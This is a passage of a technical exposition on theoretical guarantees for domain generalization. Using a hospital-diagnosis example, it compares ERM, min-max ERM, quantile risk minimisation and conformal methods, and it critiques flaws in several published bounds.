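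The result holds however much hospitals differ, and it doesn't require covariate shift. In the example where a quarter of hospitals use the reversed stamp, pooled training picks the stamp-based predictor 74% of the time with four training hospitals and about 99% of the time with 400, but that predictor's errors remain as uneven across hospitals as before.

### Splitting the gap in two

This simple bound ignores m, so it cannot show what more patients per hospital would achieve. Gouk and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

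R_Q(f) − R̂(f) = [R_Q(f) − R(f, P̄)] + [R(f, P̄) − R̂(f)].

The left bracket, the hospital gap, compares new hospitals with the training hospitals and would remain even if we knew the training hospitals' risks exactly. The right bracket, the patient gap, compares all patients of the training hospitals with those in the sample. The pooled argument bounds this same gap.

The swapping argument behind the Rademacher bound works for both. For the hospital gap, it pairs each training hospital with a fresh draw from Q and swaps the two or not according to a coin flip. The random signs now multiply whole hospitals' risks:

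Rad_Q = E[ max over f of (1/n) · (σ₁R(f, P₁) + … + σₙR(f, Pₙ)) ].

This is large if the class contains predictors that do badly at an arbitrary group of hospitals and well at the others. Together the two parts give the first half of Gouk and colleagues' Theorem 2:

E[ max over f of (R_Q(f) − R̂(f)) ] ≤ 2 Rad_N + 2 Rad_Q,

where Rad_N is the complexity of the losses on all N = nm records. (With zero-one loss, this is half the complexity of the predictions, which is why Mohri's version has no factor of 2.) For typical classes, Rad_N shrinks like 1/√(nm) and Rad_Q like 1/√n. Leaving constants aside, the sizes are:

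| Training data | Patient gap, 1/√(nm) | Hospital gap, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hospitals, 10,000 patients each | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 4 hospitals, 1,000,000 patients each | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 400 hospitals, 100 patients each | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The top and bottom rows both have 40,000 records, but spreading them over 400 hospitals makes the hospital gap ten times smaller. Having a hundred times as many patients at the same four hospitals does not change the gap.

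These figures assume a class of limited capacity. Suppose that small marks on a scan reveal which hospital it came from. A large network can then be right at any chosen group of training hospitals and wrong at all the others, so the problem with random labels recurs at the level of hospitals. The network that best matches the random signs has a risk of 1 at hospitals with a positive sign and 0 at those with a negative sign, so Rad_Q is 1/2 and the hospital term in the bound is 100%. This holds for 400 hospitals as well as for four, as long as the network can tell them apart.

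### ERM's rate, and a limit for every algorithm

Gouk and colleagues' Theorem 3 turns the uniform bound into one for pooled training. The predictor f̂ that ERM returns has a training error no higher than that of f*, the predictor with the lowest transfer risk in the class. Since f* does not depend on the sample, its training error has an expected value of exactly R_Q(f*). It follows that

E[R_Q(f̂)] − R_Q(f*) ≤ 2 Rad_N + 2 Rad_Q.

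So the excess transfer risk of ERM shrinks at a rate of 1/√(nm) + 1/√n for typical classes. Gouk and colleagues assume covariate shift, but the proof doesn't use it, and Li and colleagues state a similar result without that assumption.

Theorem 4 concerns the minimax rate, the best that any algorithm can ensure on the hardest problem that satisfies covariate shift. Write W(r) for the largest Rademacher complexity of F on any r inputs. Then the minimax excess risk is at least

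½ [W(2nm) + W(2n)] − ¼ [W(nm) + W(n)].

The proof combines two extreme kinds of problem. In one, all hospitals are identical, so the task is ordinary learning from nm examples. In the other, every patient at a given hospital has the same record and diagnosis, so the learner has only n distinct examples, however large m is. A guarantee that holds for both kinds of problem therefore cannot shrink faster than 1/√(nm) + 1/√n.

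This matches ERM's rate, and Gouk and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can do substantially better under covariate shift alone. They describe the constants in the two bounds as relatively close, but if W(r) is c/√r, the lower bound is about a tenth of the upper one. (They also appear to drop a factor of one half in the proof, when they rewrite error rates as products of labels and predictions. Restoring it would make the lower bound about a twentieth of the upper one.) With four hospitals and c = 1, a factor of ten is the difference between a hospital gap of 0.5 and one of 0.05, so the theorem leaves room for methods much better than ERM when domains are few.

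*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (ICML 2026) also derives a lower bound. It finds that, under some conditions, minimising the average error over the training domains is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The learner needs no estimate of how far the new domain is from the old ones, which is useful because nobody can measure that distance before seeing the new domain. As with Theorem 4, the result compares ERM with the best possible guarantee, which may itself be poor.

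### Unbeatable in the worst case

Both papers offer their results as at least a partial explanation of why purpose-built methods do not reliably beat ERM on DomainBed. The link seems weak, because Gouk and colleagues' proof relies on hospitals where all patients have the same record, whereas a DomainBed domain contains many different images. An algorithm could beat ERM on every realistic data set without having a better worst-case rate.

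Worst-case optimality also doesn't imply that ERM predicts well. If a class can produce every labelling, and each hospital in a huge population has one record, then training on four hospitals reveals only four labels. For any algorithm, some assignment of diagnoses to the other records gives an error of about 50%, so flipping a coin is also worst-case optimal. The minimax rate therefore cannot explain why ERM classified 85.7% of images from unseen PACS domains correctly, when guessing among the seven classes would get about 14%.

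Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a method is better than ERM should prove that it converges faster, if only by a constant factor, or show that the models in its class can extrapolate to new domains without additional data. Showing extrapolation requires specific assumptions about how the data are generated.

### An error in the high-probability version

Theorems 3 and 4 concern averages over all possible training sets. A hospital network has only one training set, so it would rather have a bound that holds with high probability. The second half of Theorem 2 in the 2024 version of Gouk and colleagues' paper offers one. In addition to two complexity terms computed from the data, it allows for bad luck in the sample with the term

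5 √( ln(3/δ) / (2nm) ).

This cannot be right, because more patients per hospital cannot make up for an unlucky choice of hospitals. Suppose that three quarters of hospitals treat only adults and the rest only children, and that a single rule determines every diagnosis, so covariate shift holds. Suppose also that the class contains only one predictor, so both complexity terms are zero. If this predictor is right about every adult and wrong about every child, its transfer risk is 25%. With four training hospitals, the chance that none of them treats children is about 32%. The training error is then zero, and for 10,000 patients per hospital the theorem limits the transfer risk to 3.6% with 95% confidence. The bound therefore fails about 32% of the time instead of at most 5%.

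The mistake comes from treating all nm examples as independent. They are independent once the hospitals are fixed, but the hospitals are also drawn at random, and replacing one hospital replaces m examples. That can change the average error by 1/n, rather than 1/(nm). The proof also takes a bound that holds on average over draws of the hospitals and applies it to each single draw.

The 2022 version of the same work, by Li and colleagues, includes the missing term. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every f satisfies

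R_Q(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad_N + 2 Rad_n + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2nm) ) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where Rad_n is the complexity on n examples. A term of the form √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) also appears in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026), which studies decisions under uncertainty with the same two-step sampling. For the adult-and-child example, the two confidence terms in Li and colleagues' bound add up to 2.24 at 95% confidence. The bound is correct but vacuous. With 400 hospitals of 100 patients each they add up to 0.24, although the simple bound from Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.068 for the same predictor.

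### Unlimited data from each domain

The single-record hospitals in Gouk and colleagues' proof are artificial. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) derives a similar limit from a problem in which domains disagree about labels. All hospitals draw patient records from the same set of k, but each has its own convention for diagnosing them. A learner with unlimited data from the training hospitals knows their conventions exactly. The next hospital may follow a different convention, so the best predictor gives each record the diagnosis that most hospitals would give it.

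Finding that majority from n hospitals is like finding out which way a coin leans from n tosses. If the lean is only about 1/√n, the tosses often point the wrong way, and each such mistake costs an excess error of about 1/√n. The theorem gives a lower bound on the excess risk that any algorithm can ensure:

c · min( (k − 1)/(nh), √((k − 1)/n) ).

Here c is an unspecified constant and h is the minimum bias the coin may have, on a scale from 0 for a fair coin to 1 for a coin that always lands the same way. Where the square root applies, the learner needs four times as many hospitals to halve the bound.

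If every hospital had all k records, a majority vote on each record would have an expected excess risk of at most 0.61/√n, however large k is. A limit that grows with k therefore seems to require hospitals that each see only some of the records. The theorem also assumes at least as many training domains as the VC dimension of the class, and for large networks no image benchmark has close to that many. This restriction matters less than the first, because a learner with more domains can always ignore some, so having fewer cannot make the problem easier.

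Wang, Wu and Zhang used the coloured digits to test how the number of domains affects accuracy. In their version, the rate at which colour agrees with the label is a random number between 0 and 1 in each training domain, and exactly one half in the test domain. A classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in the test domain for ERM, IRM and MLDG, which simulates changes of domain during training.

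| Training domains | ERM | IRM | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 71.1% | 73.9% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

Part of the rise occurs because colour is less likely to predict the pooled labels well when there are more domains. Colour predicts them better than shape does only if the average agreement rate is above 75% or below 25%, which has a 1 in 12 chance with four random rates. In those cases, an ideal learner would follow colour and get 50% in the test domain. Otherwise it would follow shape and get 75%, so its average would be about 73%. The networks got 67.0%, so they relied on colour more than an ideal learner would. With 192 domains, the average agreement is almost certainly close to 50%, so colour is nearly useless in the pool too.

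Each domain had about 7,000 images, so adding domains also added images. The upward trend mostly persisted in separate experiments with 1,000 to 20,000 images per domain, but Wang, Wu and Zhang ran each one only once. They used default settings for every method, which may explain some of IRM's weakness.

They go further and attribute the failures on the original coloured digits to a lack of training domains, which is an incomplete explanation. With a thousand more training domains whose agreement rates lay between the original 80% and 90%, ERM would still rely on colour, which is right only 10% of the time in that benchmark's test domain. The domains in the experiment helped because they were numerous and also came from a population centred on the test domain.

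Another objection, from Zheng and Teng (2026) in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, is that a shortage of domains can explain poor results but not why ERM sometimes does well with only a few domains. This applies to every bound of this kind. On the DomainBed data sets, with one domain held out for testing, 1/√n lies between 0.45 and 0.71. In the WILDS collection, Wang, Wu and Zhang count 5 domains in one data set, 323 in another and 120,084 in a third, for which 1/√n is 0.45, 0.056 and 0.003. Such a bound can be informative only on the data sets with the most domains, and then only for classes of limited capacity.

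### Using the distance between domains

The hospital term is large partly because the bounds allow a predictor's risk to be anything from 0 to 1 at each new hospital. If a predictor's risk typically varies by five percentage points between hospitals, its average over four of them is typically within about 2.5 points of the transfer risk. This low variation can tighten a bound only if a limit on the variation can be established in advance.

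Wang, Bai and colleagues do so with the geometry of the representation space, the space of features that a network computes from its inputs. They assume that the risks at two domains differ by no more than the transport distance between them, the average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They then bound the distance from each domain to ν, the average of all domains. Two numbers enter this bound:

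- C measures how unevenly inputs can be spread across domains. For each domain, take the ratio of an input's probability there to its probability under ν, square it and average over ν. C is the largest such average. It would be 1 if all domains were identical.
- K is a lower limit on the curvature of the space. It is positive for a sphere, and greater for a smaller sphere.

Under these assumptions, a predictor's risks at two domains differ by at most 2√(2(C − 1)/K). Replacing one training domain therefore moves the average risk by at most 1/n of that. McDiarmid's inequality then gives a confidence term of order

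√( (C − 1) ln(2/δ) / (nK) ).

Wang, Bai and colleagues quote the faulty bound from the 2024 paper for comparison but derive this term separately, so the error does not affect it. Their full bound also contains a complexity term for the domains, similar to Rad_Q, and terms for the finite sample from each domain.

The new term improves on the ordinary one only if K is more than 8(C − 1), since risks between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. If children make up a quarter of all patients and some hospitals treat only children, C is at least 4 and K has to exceed 24. Shrinking the representation is an easy way to raise K, since making all distances ten times smaller multiplies K by 100. But this makes the assumption linking risk to distance harder to satisfy, because the same change in risk has to happen over a tenth of the distance.

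In their experiments, Wang, Bai and colleagues confined the representations to spheres and varied the radius. On PACS, Office-Home and a collection of digit images, smaller spheres usually went with a smaller gap between training and test error, except on the PACS photographs, where the gap was small for every radius. A single small sphere made training difficult, so they used several spheres with separate centres, which the theorem does not obviously cover. The results suggest that limiting the radius can be useful regularisation, but they don't show that the bound is tight enough to certify a model.

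### Predictors that see the new domain's inputs

Blanchard, Lee and Scott considered marginal transfer learning predictors, which use a batch of the new hospital's patients as well as the individual case. Their kernel method bases each prediction on similar training cases. Two cases count as similar only if both the patients and their hospitals' batches are similar.

In the stamp example, suppose that 10% of patients are ill at every hospital. Hospitals that stamp the ill then stamp 10% of their scans, and hospitals that stamp the healthy stamp 90%. Given a large enough batch of scans, a predictor can identify the hospital's convention and diagnose every patient correctly. Given only one scan's stamp, the best rule is to call every patient healthy, which is wrong 10% of the time, because even a stamped scan is three times as likely to come from a healthy patient as from an ill one. If half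 of all patients are ill, both kinds of hospital stamp half of their scans, so the predictor cannot identify the convention from the batch.

The two-level argument carries over if we treat the batch and the patient together as a single input. The limits that Gouk and colleagues prove do not apply to predictors that use the batch, because those limits concern algorithms whose predictors take individual inputs. Under covariate shift the batch helps little anyway, because the right answer for a given record is the same in every domain. The batch can then help only if the class of predictors is too limited to contain that common rule.

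Learning how to use the batch is also hard with few domains. Forty thousand patients from four hospitals provide only four examples of how a hospital's batch relates to its convention. If all four hospitals stamp the scans of ill patients, nothing in the data shows that a batch with 90% of its scans stamped would indicate the opposite convention.

### Are the domains independent draws?

The guarantees in this model assume that training and test domains are independent draws from one population. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) derives its bounds from a relaxed form of this assumption and describes it as "easily satisfied in practice". That seems too optimistic for the usual benchmarks. Researchers chose the four styles of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and it is hard to name a population from which these are a random sample. In the original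 coloured digits, Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately made the test domain different from the training domains.

Hospitals are a more natural population, but the ones that supply data are rarely a random sample of it, because research centres are more likely to have the staff and systems to collect records. Suppose a predictor has a risk of 5% at research hospitals and 30% at rural ones, and each kind makes up half of the population. If only research hospitals contribute data, the observed error approaches 5% as their number grows, but the average risk over all hospitals stays at 17.5%.

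A separate problem is that the training domains may not be independent. If 400 hospitals belong to 20 chains, and all the hospitals in a chain share equipment and procedures, the sample may contain little more information than 20 independent hospitals. The hospital gap is then about 0.22 instead of 0.05. Artificial domains are also dependent. In one experiment, Wang, Bai and colleagues turned three training domains into six by mixing image features from different domains. This usually reduced the gap between training and test error, but the number of independent draws was still at most three.

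The premise that domains are a random sample cannot be checked with four domains, since almost any four are compatible with some population. A study can be designed to make it true, however. For example, a health authority could choose hospitals at random from its register and test a finished model on patients from each. Hoeffding's inequality also covers random draws without replacement from a finite list. With 400 hospitals that had no part in training, the model's average error across the register would be within 6.8 percentage points of the average observed in the sample, with 95% confidence. Each hospital counts equally in this average, whatever its size, and a small clinic where the model fails completely barely changes it.

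## Guarantees for nearly every new domain

We can require an error rate of at most τ at all but a small share γ of new hospitals, which is stricter than requiring a low average error. The guarantees for this target still assume that hospitals are a random sample from the meta-distribution Q.

### From an average to most domains

A crude way to reach this target is to start from a bound on the average. Suppose that a predictor's risk has mean μ and standard deviation σ across domains. Li and colleagues apply Cantelli's inequality, which shows that on at least a share 1 − γ of domains

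R(f, P) ≤ μ + σ √( (1 − γ)/γ ).

For a mean of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.10 and γ = 5%, the limit is 0.54. A predictor that misdiagnoses 10% of patients on average could therefore misdiagnose more than half at one hospital in twenty. The mean and standard deviation alone can't guarantee a lower limit, because risks of 0.54 at 5% of hospitals and 0.077 at the others have this mean and standard deviation. If the risks followed a bell curve, 95% of hospitals would be below 0.26.

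The standard deviation is also hard to estimate from few hospitals. In the example with two levels of risk, four training hospitals include none of the bad ones 81% of the time, and their risks then do not vary. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the variance with the mean risk, which is at least as large when losses lie between 0 and 1. The limit becomes μ + √(μ(1 − γ)/γ), which is 1.48 in the example and so vacuous. Markov's inequality gives the simpler limit μ/γ, which is lower than theirs whenever theirs is below 1. For 95% of hospitals, Markov's limit is informative only if the average risk is below 5%.

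### Counting failures directly

It is more efficient to count each hospital as a pass or a fail. Suppose that a finished model has a risk above τ at more than 5% of hospitals. The chance that 59 randomly chosen hospitals include none of these is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. If the model passes at all 59, we can therefore be 95% confident that it fails at no more than 5% of hospitals. For a predictor chosen from a million candidates, the union bound raises the number to 328. (Both figures assume enough patients to know the risk at each hospital.)

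The guarantee for the average needed about 3,500 hospitals to bring the gap for the same class down to 0.05. This guarantee needs fewer because the permitted share of failures shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, as in ordinary learning when the class contains a perfect rule. However, it requires the chosen predictor to pass at every training hospital.

### The domain shattering dimension

The union bound fails for infinite classes, so Dwork and colleagues replace the number of predictors with a measure modelled on the VC dimension. They define a predictor's domain error, Er(f), as the share of domains on which its risk exceeds τ.

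Given a margin α, a predictor is good at a hospital if its risk there is below τ − α, bad if its risk is above τ, and neither otherwise. A class shatters a set of hospitals if, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some predictor in the class is good at all the hospitals in one group and bad at all those in the other. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

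For example, let τ be 30% and α 10%, and suppose that half of all patients are ill. The class contains four predictors:

| Predictor | Hospital that stamps the ill | Hospital that stamps the healthy |
|---|---|---|
| A stamp means ill | 0% | 100% |
| A stamp means healthy | 100% | 0% |
| Lungs only | 15% | 15% |
| Everyone is healthy | 50% | 50% |

All four combinations of good and bad occur, so the class shatters these two hospitals. If another hospital also stamps the ill, and the lungs are equally informative there, each predictor has the same risk at that hospital as at the one in the table that stamps the ill, so no predictor can be good at one and bad at the other. The dimension is therefore 2, however many hospitals follow these two conventions. It also depends on the threshold τ. If τ is 55%, no predictor is bad at both hospitals, so the dimension falls to 1.

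### Min-max ERM and its guarantee

Min-max ERM chooses the predictor that minimises the highest training error across hospitals, which protects the training hospitals. Dwork and colleagues show that it also protects new hospitals if the class contains a predictor f* that does well everywhere.

Suppose that each training hospital supplies enough patients to estimate every predictor's risk to within ε, and that f* has a risk of at most τ − α − 2ε at every hospital that Q can produce. The highest estimated risk of f* across the training hospitals is then below τ − α − ε. The highest estimated risk of the chosen predictor f̂ is no greater than that of f*, so f̂ has a true risk below τ − α at every training hospital and is therefore good at all of them.

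The rest of the proof shows that a predictor that is good at all n training hospitals is rarely bad at new ones. It uses an imaginary second sample of n hospitals, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did with records. If a predictor is bad at more than a share γ of all hospitals, it is probably bad at more than γn/2 of those in the second sample. If the 2n hospitals are split at random into two halves, the probability that all the hospitals where the predictor is bad fall in the second half is at most (1 − γ/4)ⁿ.

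The union bound then needs the number of different good-and-bad patterns on the 2n hospitals, and the undecided cases complicate the count. A theorem by Noga Alon and colleagues shows how to fill them in as good or bad so that at most (2n) to the power of O(d log n) patterns remain, where d is now the domain shattering dimension. Solving for γ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Er(f̂) ≤ C · (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

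for some constant C. The margin matters because f̂ is good at the training hospitals but only has to avoid being bad at new ones. An undecided hospital counts as a success, since the risk there is at most τ.

If C were 1, the limit for a class of dimension 2 would be 19% at 95% confidence with 400 hospitals and vacuous with four. Counting the four predictors in the table directly gives a limit of 1.1% with 400 hospitals, so the general bound is loose for small classes.

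### How tight the bound is

No lower bound can match this one for every family of domains. If the hospitals see entirely different kinds of patients, a learner that knows the family can build the best predictor for all of them without any data, even if the dimension is large. Dwork and colleagues therefore expand the family with a domain where every predictor in the class is always right and a counterpart to each of the d shattered domains. Each counterpart is built partly from the same patients as the original domain, with their labels reversed, so no predictor can do well on both.

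Most random draws then produce the uninformative domain. The remaining draws produce one member of each pair, and a learner that has not yet seen a pair must guess which member exists. To guarantee a domain error of γ, any algorithm needs to see about half of the d rare domains, which takes on the order of d/γ draws. The resulting lower bound on the domain error is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, which matches the upper bound except for the factor log² n. However, the lower bound applies to a somewhat stricter risk threshold, which is just under 22% when τ = 30% and α = 10%.

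For a class of VC dimension v, the domain shattering dimension is at most of order v log(1/α), and some classes reach this order. Blood-oxygen thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, illustrate why the bound depends on the margin α. Dwork and colleagues construct domains in which the correct label alternates along the scale, so moving the cut-off one step changes the risk from just below 30% to just above it, or back. Thresholds can shatter at least four such domains with a margin of 1%, and at least seven with a margin of 0.1%.

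This result is compatible with *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, even though that paper found that linear rules have infinite dimension when the domains are unrestricted. Its analysis has no margin between passing and failing. In its construction, the gap between passing and failing roughly halves with each additional domain, so a fixed margin would limit how many domains the rules can shatter. Learning to do well on most new domains is therefore possible for any class of finite VC dimension, if a small margin is acceptable.

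### The case against pooled training

Dwork and colleagues use an example to argue that pooled training can fail at this target. A steady predictor has a risk of 30% at every hospital. An uneven predictor has a risk of 0% at half of the hospitals and 50% at the others, where it does no better than a coin flip. Pooled training selects the uneven predictor because its average risk is lower, at 25%.

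With four training hospitals and many patients at each, pooled training picks the uneven predictor unless that predictor does badly at three or more of them, so it picks it 69% of the time. With 400 hospitals, it almost always picks the uneven predictor. Min-max ERM picks the steady predictor unless the uneven one does well at every training hospital, so with four hospitals it picks the steady one 94% of the time.

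Which predictor is better depends on the threshold τ. If τ is 40%, the steady predictor passes at every hospital and the uneven one fails at half of them. If τ is 10%, the steady predictor fails at every hospital, but min-max ERM still selects it because the procedure does not use τ. The theorem does not apply in that case, since neither predictor passes at every hospital. The example therefore shows a disadvantage of pooled training only for thresholds from 30% up to 50%.

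Pooled training also does well on the stricter target when some predictor is nearly perfect everywhere. If the class contains a predictor with a risk of at most 1% at every hospital, pooled training finds one with an average risk of about 1% or less, given enough hospitals and patients. By Markov's inequality, that predictor's risk exceeds 20% at no more than about 5% of hospitals.

### The same objective without a random sample

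Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the min-max objective to neural networks by minimising the highest of the training groups' average losses. Like multi-distribution learning, it does not assume that the domains are a random sample, so the guarantees for both cover only the observed domains and mixtures of them. They cover mixtures because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on its component domains, which cannot exceed the highest of those risks.

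The test domain for the coloured digits is not a mixture of the two training domains, so group DRO is expected to fail there, and it does. In experiments by Eastwood and colleagues, it reached 27.3% accuracy, compared with 27.9% for ERM.

More surprisingly, group DRO also did badly on photographs from wildlife cameras, despite having 243 training cameras. On 48 unseen cameras, its average loss was 1.73, compared with 1.31 for ERM, and 90% of cameras had a loss below 3.36, compared with 2.73 for ERM. (The loss is higher when the model gives the correct species less probability, and it can exceed 1.) This does not contradict the theorem for min-max ERM, because a large network may be able to do well on the training cameras without doing well on others. The test cameras may also have been harder than a random sample.

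### Minimising a quantile of the risk

Min-max ERM is sensitive to a single hospital where every predictor does badly. Suppose that 1% of hospitals have a faulty scanner, so that every predictor is wrong about at least half of their patients. A sample of 400 hospitals has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If it does, min-max ERM ranks a predictor with a risk of 10% at all the other hospitals no higher than one with a risk of 50% everywhere.

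Eastwood and colleagues propose quantile risk minimisation, which ignores a chosen share of the worst domains. It minimises the q-quantile of the risk, the value that the risk does not exceed on a share q of domains, such as 95%. Setting q = 50% minimises the risk at the median hospital, and q = 100% minimises the risk at the worst. Between the steady and the uneven predictor, q = 90% selects the steady one and q = 50% selects the uneven one.

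A high quantile of the error is hard to estimate from only a few training domains. EQRM, the practical version of the method, therefore places a small bell curve around each domain's error and takes the quantile of the combined curve. This quantile can exceed the highest observed error, and does so by more when the errors vary more.

In the coloured-digits example, a predictor that uses shape has an error of 25% in both training domains, so its curve has no width and its quantile is 25% at every level. A predictor that uses colour has errors of 10% and 20%. With one of the standard rules for the width of the bell curves, its quantile exceeds 25% above a level of about 88%, so the method selects shape above that level. The networks behaved similarly when Eastwood and colleagues first trained them with ERM. EQRM then reached 71.4% accuracy in the test domain, close to the 72.1% of a network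 trained on grey images, but from a random start it reached only 53.4%. This success depends on the smoothing's assumption that risks which vary in training will vary further in new domains, and two training domains are too few to guarantee that statistically.

Eastwood and colleagues state a guarantee for many domains: the estimated quantile at level q is close to the true quantile at a slightly lower level, and the difference in level shrinks as the number of domains grows. But their proof has a gap. They limit the number of different risk curves that the smoothing can produce, and then treat this as a limit on the number of predictors to check.

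Suppose a flexible network recognises the training hospitals from marks on their scans, makes no errors there, and is wrong about at least half of the patients at every other hospital. The estimated quantile is then close to zero, while the true one is at least 50%. The stated bound wrongly implies that this gap is unlikely given enough hospitals, because it has no term for the network's capacity to treat hospitals differently.

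For a finite class, the result is easy to repair. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which the proof already uses, limits the error in one predictor's whole risk curve. With a union bound over the class, the level can be off by at most

√( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n) ),

apart from the error in estimating each hospital's risk. For a million predictors and 400 hospitals this is 0.15. If the chosen predictor has a risk of at most 12% at 95% of the training hospitals, we can be 95% confident that the same holds at 80% of all hospitals. A predictor from the same class that passes at every training hospital passes at about 96% of all hospitals, with the same confidence. Tolerating some failures therefore costs a good deal of precision.

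On the wildlife cameras, EQRM did improve the results for the worst domains. With the level set to 90%, its loss was below 1.81 on 90% of unseen cameras, compared with 2.73 for ERM. Only the 90% and 99% settings gave the lowest loss at their own quantiles, although Eastwood and colleagues say that each setting tends to do so. The 90% setting beat the 25%, 50% and 75% settings at the 50% and 75% quantiles and had the lowest average loss. With 48 test cameras, the 99% quantile depends almost entirely on the worst one or two.

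A collection of molecules with 43,793 test domains provides a larger sample. The average loss was almost the same for ERM (0.051) and EQRM (0.053), but the 99% setting reduced the highest loss from 16.0 to 7.2. However, each domain contained only about four molecules, so a domain's measured loss is a poor estimate of its true risk.

### Predictors that return several labels

A predictor can also pass at more hospitals by giving less precise answers. A set-valued predictor may return "ill", "healthy" or both. It passes at a hospital if, for each diagnosis, its answer includes that diagnosis for at least 90% of the patients who have it. A predictor that always returns both labels passes everywhere, so the aim is to pass at nearly every hospital while keeping the sets small.

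*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* proves a guarantee for linear rules when the patients with each diagnosis follow a Gaussian distribution at every hospital. The centre of the distribution may move freely between hospitals, but its shape may change only in scale. A rule that passes at all the training hospitals then fails at no more than a share ε of new ones, given a number of training hospitals of order

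k² (p + ln(k/δ)) / ε²

for k labels and p input values. For two diagnoses, 20 laboratory values and ε = 5%, this is about 38,000 hospitals, leaving constants aside. Because the theorem covers only rules that pass at every training hospital, standard arguments should reduce the 1/ε² to roughly 1/ε.

The paper tests two methods on neural networks. Robust conformal prediction trains one classifier on the pooled data. For each label and each training domain, it finds the cut-off score that 90% of the cases with that label exceed, then uses the most lenient of these cut-offs. SET-COVER trains the network to meet the requirement by increasing the penalty for any domain and label where the network falls short. The table shows the share of unseen domains where each method passed, with the typical number of labels per answer in brackets.

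| Task | ERM | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue scans (2 labels, each patient a domain) | 63% (1.00) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| Land use in satellite images (3 labels) | 8% (1.00) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Animals in wildlife photographs (3 labels) | 71% (1.00) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

Answers on the tissue scans contained an average of 1.79 of the two possible labels, so most were "tumour or no tumour", which makes the 93% less impressive. SET-COVER gives much more useful answers, but it fails in 18% to 29% of new domains.

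Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas proposed an earlier conformal method in 2018. It aims for 90% coverage on average over domains, so coverage can fall below 90% in many of them. On the tissue scans, two adaptations of the method passed for only 33% and 45% of patients.

Robust conformal prediction would have its own guarantee if it set the cut-offs on hospitals that were not used in training. With one label and n such hospitals, each with many patients, the next hospital is as likely as any of the others to need the most lenient cut-off, so the chance that it needs a more lenient one than all n is at most 1/(n + 1). For two labels, the chance of failure is at most 2/(n + 1), which is 40% with four hospitals and 5% with 39. This argument works for any classifier, however complex, because the classifier is fixed before the new hospitals are drawn. However, it does not limit the size of the prediction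 sets, and hospitals used to set the cut-offs cannot also be used for training.

### What the premises require

All of these guarantees depend on the hospitals being independent draws, which Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true. They suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data with the desired level q, and using the model at all US hospitals, where it would succeed with probability about q. But 100 hospitals are too few for that precision. With a million candidate predictors, the level could be off by up to 0.30, so a nominal 95% could mean 65%.

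The min-max guarantee also assumes that some predictor does well at every hospital, which nobody can confirm from a sample of hospitals. A predictor can do well at 400 sampled hospitals and still fail completely at one hospital in a thousand. As in the faulty-scanner example, even a few bad hospitals can make the guarantee useless by forcing τ above 50%. Quantile risk minimisation and the conformal argument do not assume that such a predictor exists.

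Complexity is the hardest obstacle for large networks. A network that can distinguish the training hospitals from one another shatters all of them, so the dimension is at least the number of training hospitals. The bound is then vacuous, as is the Rademacher bound on the average.

For simpler classes the dimension may be small, but Dwork and colleagues note that it is generally difficult to compute. The upper bound based on the VC dimension is too loose to use instead. For linear rules on 20 laboratory values and a margin of 10%, that bound is about 48, and a domain error of 5% would then require over 100,000 hospitals, ignoring constants. If the hospitals fall into a few groups, and no predictor's risk differs by more than α between hospitals in the same group, the dimension is at most the number of groups. But to use this fact we need to know how much the hospitals differ.

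## Guarantees when new domains are close to the training domains

Hospitals that supply data are rarely a random sample, and even a random sample of four would give weak guarantees. Another family of guarantees holds if the fifth hospital's patients differ from the training mixture by no more than a stated amount, however that hospital was selected. These guarantees can be useful with few training hospitals, and they apply to one particular new hospital as well as to an average over many.

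### A limit on the density ratio

Let T be the distribution of the new domain, and call a record together with its diagnosis a case. Suppose that no group of cases is more than ρ times as likely under T as under the training mixture P̄. The cases that a predictor f gets wrong form one such group, so

R(f, T) = T(f is wrong) ≤ ρ · P̄(f is wrong) = ρ · R(f, P̄).

If ρ is 3 and the mixture risk is 5%, the error at the fifth hospital is at most 15%. It reaches 15% if 5% of pooled patients and 15% of the fifth hospital's patients have a certain condition, and the predictor is wrong about all of those patients and no others. If 5% is the training error rather than the mixture risk, the limit rises to 17.8% in the example with a million predictors, because the mixture risk can then be as high as 5.94%.

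In an equal mixture of n training hospitals, no group of cases can be more than n times as likely at one hospital as in the mixture. The rule that a single training hospital's risk is at most n times the mixture risk is therefore a special case.

The ratio ρ is infinite if the fifth hospital has any cases that never occur in the pool. This happens, for example, if 2% of its patients are children and the training hospitals treat only adults. The bound can still be used if all the children are counted as errors, which raises the limit from 15% to 17%. This doesn't help when every input is of a new kind, because every input would then count as an error. For example, ρ is infinite for the sketches in PACS when the training images include no sketches, although pooled training classifies most of the sketches correctly. If cases are rare in the pool but common at the fifth hospital, ρ is finite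 but can be very large. If one in a million pooled patients has a condition that half of the fifth hospital's patients have, ρ is at least 500,000.

Gouk and colleagues analyse this setting in their Theorem 7, with a stricter condition. Gouk and colleagues require the ratio between any two domains to be at most ρ, so every domain must have the same support. The excess transfer risk of ERM then satisfies

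E[R_Q(f̂)] − R_Q(f*) ≤ 2ρ Rad_N + (ρ − 1) E[R̂(f̂)].

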